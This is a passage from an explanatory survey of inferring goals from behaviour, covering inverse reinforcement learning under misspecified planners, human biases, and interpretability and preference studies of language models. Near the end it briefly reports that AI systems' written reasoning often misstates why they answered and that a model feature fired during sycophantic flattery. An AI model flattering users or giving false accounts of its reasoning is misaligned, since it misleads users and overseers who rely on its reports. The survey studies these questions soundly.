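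Evans and colleagues then compared the program with human judgement in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw two earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the café, and learned that the walker knew the town. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's path and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In the second, people without this background explained the paths in their own words, 31 for Alice's and 40 for Beth's. The program and the participants agreed on the three most likely explanations for each path, and both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation. For example, Alice might not have known that the nearer donut store was open.

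The third experiment most directly tested whether people assume that someone values most what she chooses most often. Fifty people saw a walker go to a donut store twice and to the café once, by Beth's detour. Fifty-four percent thought the walker preferred the café, and the program gave this a probability of 59 percent. A version of the program without hyperbolic discounting rated a preference for the donuts as more likely. The experiment shows that many people don't simply count choices, though with a margin of error of 7 points, they may not be a majority. Like Baker's aliens, the walkers had no real goals to check the answers against, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement among their priorities.

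### When the observer knows the bias exactly

Suppose an observer knows precisely how a woman discounts the future and whether she foresees her own changes of mind. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that he may still be unable to work out what she would do if she were consistent. They use the example of joining a gym. Joining costs the woman 1, exercising costs her 16, and she later enjoys a benefit of 30. Going home is worth 0 at any point, and *k* is 1. The whole plan looks different before and after she joins:

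- before joining: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home
- after joining: −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home

If she is naive, she joins and then goes home without exercising. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and never joins. Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* planner, who sticks to her original plan and exercises.

Now suppose the observer sees her join and go home, and correctly concludes that she is naive. Her behaviour fits the rewards in the first row of this table, but it fits those in the second equally well:

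| | Join | Exercise | Later benefit | Go home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Likes joining things | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In both rows, the best plan that starts with joining looks worth 1 beforehand, and exercising looks worth −1 afterwards, so the two women would behave identically and even make random slips equally often. But without discounting, the first woman would do best to exercise, for a total reward of 13, while the second would do best to join and go home, for a total of 1. A friend should therefore drive the first woman to the gym and leave the second alone.

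Skalse and Abate show that the problem is general. If a task eventually ends and the agent has some control over what happens, then for any reward function the agent might have, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the agent's discounting matches exponential discounting for the first step of delay. The result covers naive, sophisticated and resolute agents.

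An observer who corrects for impatience also assumes that impatience is a mistake. But the first woman may really care more about the present, in which case skipping the gym serves her preferences at the time. Her behaviour is consistent with both interpretations, so treating the undiscounted rewards as what she wants is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

### Which wrong planners give the right goals?

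More often, the observer has the wrong planner. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this case, which researchers call misspecification. They set it up as follows:

1. The person has a true reward function *R*, and her real planner *g* turns it into her policy, *g*(*R*).
2. The observer assumes a planner *f* and finds some reward function *R*′ that would explain her policy, so that *f*(*R*′) = *g*(*R*).
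3. The planner *f* is *robust to misspecification* with *g* if every *R*′ that he could find in this way is close enough to *R*.

The definition also requires that *f* would give a close enough answer if it were true, that it can explain any policy *g* produces, and that *f* and *g* really are different. Skalse and Abate consider two standards for "close enough". The weaker is that *R* and *R*′ have the same optimal policies, and the stronger is that they rank all possible policies in the same order. Given unlimited data, the results for two common planners are:

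| Assumed planner | Finds the right optimal policies | Finds the right ranking of policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | only if the assumption is exactly true | not even then |
| Boltzmann-rational | if the person takes the best actions most often in every situation | only if the person is Boltzmann-rational, perhaps with a different β |

Perfect rationality does badly at ranking because a rational person's choices reveal only her favourite option. The Boltzmann planner is much more forgiving. It doesn't matter if the observer gets β wrong, provided that he has seen the whole policy and that β is positive. (After a single action, β still affects how confident he should be.)

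The difference between the two standards can matter in practice. Suppose a man likes tea best, then coffee, then water. He chooses tea 60 percent of the time, but out of habit he has water 30 percent of the time and coffee only 10 percent. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will correctly infer that he likes tea best, but will wrongly infer that he prefers water to coffee. A machine that acts on these inferences will bring him tea when there is some, and water instead of coffee when there isn't. The smoker fails even the weaker condition, because the action he most often takes isn't the best one.

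Skalse and Abate also show that neither planner is robust if the observer is wrong about how much the person discounts the future or how her actions affect the world. The same is true of almost any sensible planner. This is a serious limitation because researchers usually choose a discount rate somewhat arbitrarily, and estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

### Is nearly right good enough?

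In the 2022 results, an inferred reward function had to give exactly the right optimal policies or exactly the right ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a reward function inferred with a slightly wrong discount rate is not guaranteed to give policies similar to those of the true one, though they had supposed in 2022 that it would. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0, when the two rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. For the standard planners, a distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed, however small the error in the discount rate.

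A walk home can illustrate how a tiny error does so much damage. A woman can go straight home, which is worth 0, or stop at a friend's house. Reaching the friend's house is worth 1 to her, and the walk home from there is worth nothing. She multiplies the value of anything one step later by 0.90, but the observer thinks she multiplies it by 0.91. He could then explain her behaviour by supposing that she loses 909 on reaching her friend and gains 1,000 on the walk home:

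- at the rate he assumes: −909 + 0.91 × 1,000 = 1
- at her real rate: −909 + 0.90 × 1,000 = −9

His explanation fits her behaviour perfectly, but a machine that used his reward function with her real discount rate would steer her away from a friend she likes to visit. Larger numbers could make the error arbitrarily bad, even if the two discount rates were much closer.

The observer can make a similar error about the world. Suppose someone on a slippery floor tries to step right, but is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives 2 for each diagonal and −1 for going straight. On the slippery floor, trying to step right earns an average of 1 under both functions, so they explain the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where she always goes straight, stepping right earns 1 under the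 first function and −1 under the second.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their definition concerns the worst case, so a single bad pair of reward functions rules out a guarantee. Nobody loses 909 in reward by arriving at a friend's house and regains it all by leaving, and an observer who accepted Lewis's limits on intelligible desires would never consider this explanation. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, but the observer then has to be sure that the person's true reward function is among those he allows.

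They also prove that small errors in describing a person's behaviour can reverse her apparent preferences. If she chooses tea 50.1 percent of the time, a tiny error could make it look as though she preferred coffee. Considering only reward functions of a certain overall size doesn't prevent this, because a reward function can contain large numbers that don't affect the choice and still leave her almost indifferent. But they measure error without considering how strong a preference is, so reversing a trivial preference counts as a total failure, even though someone who hardly cares whether she gets tea or coffee would lose very little.

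Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also begin with a negative result. It concerns tasks in which actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions and any assumed planner, they can construct a real planner that is almost identical to the assumed one but leads to a badly wrong inferred reward function. This happens even though the recorded actions are the ones the real planner was most likely to produce. The two planners differ almost only at those actions. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and it is hard to see how a human bias could appear almost only at the moments that someone happened to record.

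Their positive result assumes that behaviour responds smoothly to rewards. If a man already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, making chocolate more valuable to him shouldn't make him switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues state the condition precisely as strong log-concavity, with a constant *c* that is larger when behaviour reveals differences in reward more sharply. On average over possible records,

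squared error in the rewards ≤ (2 / *c*) × error in the planner.

The error in the planner is the average gap, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the assumed and real probabilities of the person's actions in the situations she encounters. If *c* is 1, reducing this error from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the limit on the squared reward error from 0.2 to 0.1. So better models of human error give better guarantees about the inferred goals. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated biases and with real people's behaviour, though they describe a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

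The two groups mainly disagree about what an observer may take for granted. Hong and colleagues assume that, given the right planner, only one reward function would best explain the behaviour. This excludes the walk home, where many reward functions fit equally well, which they say they treat as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate reply that most real cases violate the assumption. They also object to measuring error by the numerical difference between two reward functions, since two functions with small values can differ very little and still favour opposite behaviour. Both objections seem right as criticisms of the guarantee. But an observer who already knows roughly what a person wants is in a better position than Skalse and Abate's theorems allow for.

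### Mistakes that reveal what someone wants

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person's goals are often easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's, if the observer knows the person's biases. In their example, a rational driver merges into traffic and stays in lane whether or not she likes going fast, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference. A short-sighted driver stays in lane if she prefers to go slowly, but if she likes speed she starts to overtake on the wrong side, because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see that it won't help. An observer who knows she is short-sighted can therefore infer how she feels about speed.

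Random mistakes can be informative too. If someone always picks tea over coffee, an observer learns only that she likes tea better. If a Boltzmann-rational person with a β of 1 picks tea 73 percent of the time, the observer can also infer that the difference in value is about 1.

Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality, including noise, optimism, short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting, in 20 small, randomly generated worlds. In each, they simulated people with 64 possible reward functions and measured how much probability an ideal observer would give to the true one. With enough data, seven of the eight kinds made the reward function easier to infer than perfect rationality did, at least when the bias had the right strength. The exception was a bias that distorts how people perceive gains and losses.

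These benefits depend on the observer assuming the right kind of planner. When Chan and colleagues treated a biased person as merely noisy, the observer could do worse than by ignoring the behaviour. Suppose, for example, that the smoker's observer starts with even odds that the man prefers smoking to abstaining, and assumes that he follows his preference 90 percent of the time. If the man smokes on nine of ten occasions, the odds that he prefers smoking rise to 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1. If he really wants to quit, the observer was much closer to the truth at even odds.

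Observers who identified the right kind of bias but got its strength wrong still outperformed observers who assumed noise. This suggests that knowing someone is impatient matters more than knowing her exact value of *k*. But all the people in these tests were simulated, because the inferences would be hard to check otherwise. Chan and colleagues explain that to check an inference about a real person, they would need to know her true reward function, which they could learn only by making assumptions about her biases.

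### Drivers who don't notice the ice

The Boltzmann model fitted the smoker's behaviour well but gave the wrong goal. Other biases produce behaviour that the model can't easily reproduce. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) studied simulated drivers with limited attention. Before setting off, a driver decides which objects to pay attention to, weighing how much each would improve her plan against the effort of keeping it in mind. She may also have a bias towards ignoring some kinds of object. She then plans perfectly, but as if only the objects she chose were there.

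The drivers crossed a small grid to reach a goal with a reward of 100. Hitting a traffic cone subtracted 10, and hitting a parked car subtracted 100 and ended the trip. A car on ice had a 40 percent chance of slipping sideways. An ideal driver steered around the ice, while a driver biased against noticing it drove straight across. The biased driver didn't want to drive on ice, but an observer who assumed she saw everything would have to suppose that she liked it or was careless.

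Banerjee and colleagues gave this observer 100 trips by one driver and the true rewards for the goal, cones and parked cars. The observer could add a bonus for driving on ice and another for ice between cones, and could adjust β, the discount rate and the chance of a completely random move. Even the best fit was poor. The real driver crossed two patches of ice between cones about equally often, but the fitted driver usually crossed only the first, drove more erratically and sometimes never reached the goal.

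This doesn't rule out that some other reward function could explain the driver, because the observer could choose from only a few bonuses. An unrestricted reward function could match how often she made each move in each place, but not how her moves on a single trip depend on one another. She decides what to notice before she sets off, so when she overlooks a patch of ice, she is following a plan that didn't account for it, whereas a Boltzmann-rational driver's slips at different places are independent.

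The observer can at least tell from the poor fit that his planner is wrong, a sign he never had with the smoker. Banerjee and colleagues also reversed the procedure, taking the rewards as known and solving for the biases. They recovered most of the biases quite accurately, though one about parked cars was harder to detect. Mosteller and Nogee had similarly assumed one unknown to measure the other in their gamblers.

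### When is "roughly rational" close enough?

The assumption of rough rationality works best when the observer has already narrowed down what the person might want. Skalse and Abate prove that small errors in the observer's model of behaviour cause only small errors in the inferred goals if, and only if, very different reward functions always produce clearly different behaviour. This condition doesn't hold across all possible reward functions, but it may hold for a short list. If a man walking towards a junction wants either the station or the library, his turning left or right can show which one, even if he walks unsteadily.

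*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee of this kind for inferring goals that remain useful in new environments. It assumes that the person's rewards are a weighted sum of features the observer already knows about, and that he can choose the environments in which he watches her. If she is less rational than he assumes, the guarantee still holds, with an extra error proportional to how far her behaviour falls short of the best. This error is small for a nearly rational person but would be large for the smoker, who falls short almost every time.

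Assuming the wrong planner may also affect predicted actions more than inferred goals. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated motorway. A standard method, which assumes that people plan all the way ahead, correctly predicted 55 percent of actions on the road and 63 percent on the motorway. A method which assumes that people plan only a limited distance ahead, and that this distance varies with the situation, correctly predicted 65 and 72 percent. Yet the two methods inferred consistent reward functions. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that either method was right, because nobody had an independent measure of what the participants wanted.

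The Boltzmann planner finds the right optimal policies if the person takes the best action most often in every situation, but in that case a machine could copy whatever she does most often. Inferring a reward function was meant to handle new environments and people's mistakes. But Skalse and Abate show that behaviour in one environment can't guarantee the right policy in a changed one, even if the planner is exactly right. And when someone's usual action is a mistake, a machine using the Boltzmann planner will infer that the action is what she wants.

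This kind of inference therefore needs more than the overall rationality that Davidson requires. The smoker may be sensible about his work, his money and his friends, and an interpreter could easily credit him with beliefs and goals. But an observer who wants to know whether to offer him a cigarette needs him to be rational about smoking.

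## Can more evidence replace assumptions about rationality?

A record of when the smoker smokes doesn't show whether he wants to quit. An observer could also watch him in other situations, ask him what he wants, or find out how his brain produces his decisions. Researchers can already look inside AI systems. If any of this evidence separated goals from mistakes on its own, nobody would have to assume that the agent was rational.

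### Watching the agent in other environments

Even when an observer knows that an agent is perfectly rational, many reward functions usually fit its behavior in a single environment. Amin and Singh (2016) show in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the observer can remove nearly all of this ambiguity by choosing the environments. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also like square *y*, which lies on some of the shortest paths. The observer can find out by moving the walls. If the agent chooses *y* when *x* is 11 steps away and *y* is only 4, it likes *y* too, and the observer has some idea of how much.

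In the ideal case, the observer decides where every action leads and sees what the agent would do from every starting place. He can then proceed much as Ramsey's experimenter did:

1. Pair off all the places, and let the agent either stay in one place of each pair or cross to the other. Pair off the preferred places again, and continue until only the best is left. Find the worst place in the same way.
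2. For every other place, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best place and the worst. Adjust the odds, halving the remaining range each time.

With 1,000 places, the first step takes about 20 environments, and 7 more are enough to determine every reward to within a hundredth of the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. The scale and zero point remain undetermined, which is harmless. The observer also can't rule out that the agent is indifferent, because an indifferent agent might do anything.

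In both steps, the observer treats each choice as a preference. If the agent always headed for the place it liked least, the observer would notice nothing odd in any of the 27 environments and would infer the agent's preferences in reverse order. A cautious agent would mislead the observer less. Suppose the agent values a place at 0.5, on a scale where the worst place is 0 and the best is 1, but won't give it up for a gamble between the best and the worst unless the chance of the best is at least 80 percent. The observer will record the place's value as 0.8.

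### Learning the mistakes from data

Although a planner could in principle fail differently in every environment, people's errors are probably more regular, so an observer might learn how someone errs from many similar tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who wrongly blames impatience might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine acting on that conclusion might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

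Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate an agent's planning, then worked backwards through the network from the agent's behaviour to its rewards. They assumed that the agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, since an agent that minimises the negative of its reward also plans in the same way everywhere. So they added one of two further assumptions:

- The observer knows what the agent wants in some of the tasks. The network learns the planner from those tasks, and the observer uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
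- The agent is close to rational. The network first learns to imitate simulated agents that plan perfectly, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the real agent.

They tested both methods on 12 kinds of simulated agent in small grid worlds. One was perfectly rational, and the others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or noisy, or combined noise with one of these biases. The score was the reward that a perfect planner would earn for the agent by acting on the inferred goals, as a share of the most it could have earned:

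| Assumption about the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 90% |
| Learned, starting near rationality | 86% |
| Learned, with neither advantage | 3% |

The network without either advantage predicted behaviour best. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls but kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72 percent of the perfectly rational agent's actions, against 64 percent for the network that started near rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that a perfect predictor of behaviour could be completely wrong about goals. Here an ordinary learning algorithm showed a similar gap between predicting behaviour and identifying goals, though no one had designed it to.

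Learning the planner also introduces error, because a neural network only approximates planning. When the agent really was rational, an observer with an exact rational planner scored 98 percent, and the two learned planners scored 87 and 89. The exact planner also did better than the learned ones on every bias without noise, although it assumed the agent had none. But on the Boltzmann-rational agent it scored only 9 percent. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, machines will need to combine data with what people already know about human biases.

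The rewards in the "known" tasks have to come from somewhere other than behaviour. An experimenter who pays people to win a game, for example, assumes that they want to win. The methods also assume that the agent uses the same planner in the known tasks and in the tasks that matter. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. The smoker might play cards for money sensibly, and an observer who watched him play would learn little about how he plans when cigarettes are involved.

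### Agents who are still learning

Three works from 2026 replace the assumption of rationality with a weaker or more explicit one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that doesn't yet know what it likes. A woman who has just joined a film service may try several genres before she discovers that she prefers thrillers, so her early choices aren't good evidence of her preferences.

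One version assumes only that she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that her average regret per choice, measured against always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well by always guessing that she likes her most recent choice best. If her total regret after *T* choices is at most *f*(*T*), the total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 + *f*(*T*). For example, if her total regret is 100 units after 10,000 choices, following the guesses would have lost at most 101 units, or about 0.01 per choice.

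The rule identifies only the woman's favourite. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of inferring the rewards themselves, there is a no-regret learner on whom the method's average error never shrinks to zero. Once the woman watches only thrillers, her choices don't show whether she prefers comedies to documentaries.

The other version assumes that her choices are Boltzmann-rational given her current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates approach the truth quickly enough. The observer can then estimate the rewards from how often she has chosen each option, if he knows β and the sum of the rewards. His average error shrinks over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that a method also exists for matching her eventual behaviour at a particular rate.

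Both versions assume the learner eventually chooses well, or at least chooses better options more often. If the smoker would be better off abstaining but keeps smoking for forty years, his regret grows with every cigarette, so neither guarantee applies to him.

### Agents who never choose well

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) allows agents to keep making mistakes indefinitely. An observer watches several agents who share a reward function and specifies the most that each agent's behaviour could fall short of optimal. The observer then keeps every reward function under which all the agents stay within their limits. The method doesn't require a theory of *how* the agents go wrong.

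It does require limits wide enough not to rule out the true reward function, and the smoker example shows how much depends on them. Suppose the rewards for smoking and abstaining add up to 1, with smoking really worth 0.3 to the smoker and abstaining 0.7. He smokes nine times in ten, so his average reward is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34, which is 0.36 less than he would get by always abstaining.

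- If the observer declares a limit of 0.36, he keeps every reward function that gives smoking at least 0.3. The true one survives, along with those on which the man loves smoking.
- If he declares a limit of 0.1, he keeps only reward functions that give smoking at least 0.44. He has thrown out the true one.

Observing a second person could help. If the man's sister wants the same things, never smokes, and has a limit of 0, the observer can discard every function on which smoking is better. Combined with the man's wider limit, this leaves values for smoking between 0.3 and 0.5, which is the right conclusion.

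Kim and colleagues prove two general upper bounds on how much truly optimal behaviour could lose on any surviving reward function. The first bound is small if some mixture of the observed people's behaviour is close to optimal and their limits are low. The second can be small even when nobody is close to optimal, provided that the people between them expose every badly wrong reward function and the relevant limits are almost exact. Standard methods that fit a noise level to each person, or rank people from better to worse, can stay wrong by a fixed amount in cases where the first bound is arbitrarily tight.

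The reward function that values everything equally always remains a candidate, so Kim and colleagues need further rules for choosing among the candidates. The limits are also a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. An observer must already know a good deal about how badly the smoker's habits serve him to say that he falls short by at most 0.36.

### Beliefs and preferences together

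Economists who study decisions over time often want to infer what people expect as well as what they want. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* surveys this work. In its basic model, a person maximises the total reward she expects, discounting the future at a constant rate. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the situations that could follow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

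This approach can answer questions that a record of past behaviour alone can't. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past records don't show how people would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred drivers' preferences from how they owned and traded cars under the existing tax, then computed what drivers would do under different taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce pollution.

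But the model multiplies probabilities by values, as in the umbrella example. A driver who keeps an old car may expect few repairs, or may expect many and not mind them. To infer both the driver's expectations and preferences, an economist has to determine one of them independently, for instance by assuming that drivers' expectations match the repair records. The survey gives no general guarantee that beliefs and preferences can be separated.

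The economists also have a different explanation of behaviour that looks random, in which the person is rational and knows something the observer doesn't. A suitable assumption about this hidden information gives the formula for Boltzmann rationality. If the woman leaves her umbrella at home on one grey morning in five, the formula fits equally well whether she forgot it or had a good reason, such as a lift to work. A machine that brought her the umbrella would help if she had forgotten it but would otherwise be a nuisance.

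### Predicting an agent in a new situation

Sometimes an observer only needs to know what an agent will do next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how far past behaviour determines what an AI system will do in new surroundings. They make generous assumptions: the system maximises expected utility, the observer can see the utility it gets, and the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its original surroundings (they call this being *grounded*). Only the system's beliefs about unfamiliar circumstances are unknown.

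Their main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. In the data, 40 percent of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment B works for all of these patients, and treatment A for half of them. Now the system will treat people who also take a drug that gives *everyone* good blood pressure. B seems the obvious choice, but the other 60 percent may differ in ways that nobody has recorded, and the data don't show how they would respond once their blood pressure had changed:

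- From the 40 percent, B has a lead of 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.
- From the 60 percent, the system might expect anything from a lead of 0.6 for A to a lead of 0.6 for B.
- So B's overall advantage, in the system's opinion, lies somewhere between −0.4 and 0.8.

The observer can't rule out either treatment. If 90 percent of patients had started with good blood pressure, B's lead among them would have been 0.45, and the other patients could have changed it by at most 0.1. The observer could then have been certain that the system would choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove that their condition is exact for changes of this kind, meaning that whenever it fails, some set of beliefs that fits all the data would lead the system to make the other choice.

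They also show what happens under weaker assumptions. If the system's beliefs about its original surroundings may be slightly wrong, the lower end of the range for B falls from −0.4 to −0.55 in their example. If the system pursues a goal of its own that agrees with the observed utility at least 90 percent of the time when a patient recovers, the lower end is −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's goal relates to recovery, the lower end is −1, so his data place no limit on how strongly the system might prefer A. And if he tells the system only that something about the patients has changed, without saying what, he can't rule out any decision, however rational the system is.

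Bellot and colleagues thus assume the goal and the rationality that other observers are trying to discover, and still get only a range. Watching the system in several environments narrows the range, because its behavior in each one reveals more of what it believes.

### Asking the agent

The observer could ask the smoker what he wants. If he says he wants to quit, most people would take this as better evidence of his goal than the number of cigarettes he smokes, and they would usually be right.

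But a policy describes everything an agent does, including what it says, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers speech. On the greedy planner-reward pair, the man wants to smoke and also wants to *say* that he would like to quit. People do say such things to please their doctors. To use his answer as evidence about cigarettes, the observer must assume that the man is honest, knows what he wants, and uses the words in the usual way. Davidson's interpreter has the same difficulty with the sentences a speaker holds true.

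People don't always describe their own values and mistakes reliably. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study by Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig, in which people's answers about their values changed with the order of the questions, and later work showing that people tend to overlook their own biases. They conclude that an observer can't simply accept a person's account of which of her actions were mistakes, because she might have given a different account if her history had been slightly different.

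This is a good reason not to treat one answer as final, but answers are still evidence. If the smoker says the same thing to his doctor, his wife and a stranger, pays for a course of treatment and is miserable when it fails, it would be strange to insist that he only wants to please people. The observer still assumes that what people say has some regular connection with what they want. He can check this assumption for one statement by relying on others, but not for all statements at once.

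Some AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, but a reader who takes a line such as "my goal is to help the user" at face value is still trusting a report, as he would be when interviewing a person. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers notes that this written reasoning often gives a false account of why the system answered as it did, and probably leaves out much of what influenced the answer.

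### Two programs that make the same call

An observer who could see how decisions came about might not have to trust any reports. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice holds two kings and has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice has to call, so that they compare hands, or fold. She may want to win money, or she may want Bob, in which case she would like to cheer him up by losing to him. *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* sets out what she would do:

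| | Thinks she has the better hand | Thinks Bob has the better hand |
|---|---|---|
| Wants money | call | fold |
| Wants Bob | fold | call |

Alice calls. Her action rules out two of the four combinations, but she might still want either thing and believe either thing. Armstrong and Mindermann then imagine two programs that she might be running:

- The money program estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and calls if it is above one half.
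- The love program estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour, and calls if it is *below* one half.

Both Alices call in this hand, the first finding that her cards are very strong and the second that Bob looks sure of himself. Anyone who could read the code would say that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob.

But someone reading the code relies on the variable names. In the love program, the number that must be below one half is called the probability of winning, but it could instead be the probability that *Bob* will win. The same steps would then have Alice treat his confidence as a bluff, conclude that he will probably lose, and call to take his money. Paying attention to Bob doesn't show that Alice is in love either, since *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* describes a program that combines both clues and calls when the resulting chance of winning is high.

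An observer could find out what the number stands for by comparing it with the results of many hands, if he assumed that Alice's estimates are mostly right. This assumption is Davidson's principle of charity applied to a variable. If the number is usually high when Alice has the better cards, it is then probably her own chance of winning. But if Alice were hopeless at reading Bob, a number that stood for her own chance of winning might be high mainly when Bob was about to win.

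### From Davidson's evidence to Lewis's

Davidson's interpreter can use only behaviour and its circumstances as evidence, so if two Alices would behave alike in every possible hand and conversation, she has to interpret them alike. Lewis's interpreter has all the physical facts and may consider which inner states cause the behaviour. Intentional realists have the most reason to welcome this extra evidence.

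Lewis knew that nobody could collect all of this evidence for a human being. Chalmers points out that this is much more feasible for an AI system, because its developers can record its whole structure, every internal activation and how it responds to any input. He proposes a third version of the project, *computational* interpretation, which uses these facts and the relevant facts about the environment to work out what the system believes and wants. The long-term aim is to produce a "thought log". For a chess program, part of the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move.

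Chalmers uses "belief" and "goal" loosely enough to include a thermostat's goal of reaching 70 degrees, so the project doesn't have to wait for philosophers to agree on whether machines have minds. He insists that the log must contain whole propositions and the system's attitude to them. A list of active concepts isn't enough, because a machine in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be considering killing humans or avoiding killing them. The log also needs the attitude, because expecting a war is very different from wanting one.

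An interpreter who knows a system's computations still needs a theory of what makes an internal state represent something. According to Chalmers, most such theories use one or both of two principles. Under the *information* principle, a state represents what it normally correlates with. Under the *use* principle, what a state represents depends on what it causes. In the usual version of the use principle for desire, a system wants an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true.

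Current methods work best for states that resemble beliefs. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained a second, simpler program to tell from the network's activity which squares held black or white pieces. When they altered the activity so that it indicated a white piece instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. The state therefore passed both tests, since it correlated with the piece and the network used it as information about the piece.

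Chalmers doesn't see how to extend this method to goals. To train such a program, a researcher needs examples for which she already knows the right answer. She can check where the pieces are by looking at the board, but she has no independent way to check what the network's goals are. Shah and colleagues had the same difficulty with their "known" rewards. Another method breaks a language model's activity down into millions of simpler features, one of which was active when the model was being sycophantic. This could mean that the model had the goal of flattering people, but Chalmers notes that the feature could also just mark a habit, and a system can flatter people without having any concept of flattery.

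The use principle also brings back a weak assumption of rationality. Chalmers thinks it plausible that believing and desiring partly consist in a tendency to do what one believes will satisfy one's desires. Someone who applies the principle to a machine's inner states therefore assumes that these states mostly work together sensibly, as Davidson's interpreter assumes about a speaker. Inner evidence can still show that the woman with the umbrella never compares the options on clear mornings and just repeats what she did on grey ones, which no record of her behaviour could reveal. But to say that this habit works against her wishes, the observer also needs to find some other state that counts as her wish.

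### Do language models have preferences?

Because language models can answer thousands of questions about what they would choose, researchers can test whether a single utility function accounts for a model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) by giving models choices between pairs of outcomes. They found that a single function could account for the answers to a considerable extent, and that more capable models were more coherent. Developers had not intended some of the values, such as ranking people of some nationalities above others. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in these models, and that developers should examine and shape them directly.

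Other tests have found that small changes in how a question is presented can affect the answer more than its content does. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models the same voting problem in two logically equivalent wordings, 20 times each. The models chose option B 4.3 percent of the time with one wording and 68.8 percent with the other. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) offered 30 models a choice between a short-term and a long-term option, then reversed the order of the options. In the worst cases, fewer than 10 percent of the answers stayed the same, which means those models were mostly choosing by position. Renaming the options made little difference to most models, at least for the clearest choices.

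The usual way to stop the order of the options from favouring any one of them is to randomise it, as *Style over Story* (2025) does in a study of models' preferences among kinds of story. But if a model always picks whichever option comes first, random ordering will make it look indifferent, with each option winning half the time. The systematic bias then looks like noise, and someone who sees only the averages may fit a Boltzmann-rational model to it. It is better to report how often the model chooses the same option when the order changes, since that shows whether it has a stable preference to measure.

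Even perfectly coherent answers would show only that one can describe the model as maximising a utility function, which is all a representation theorem establishes. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences also act as incentives. They inferred what models valued from their reported choices, then offered them highly valued outcomes in return for good work on realistic tasks. They conclude that coherent preferences in choice experiments are not evidence that those preferences motivate a model or affect its behaviour elsewhere.

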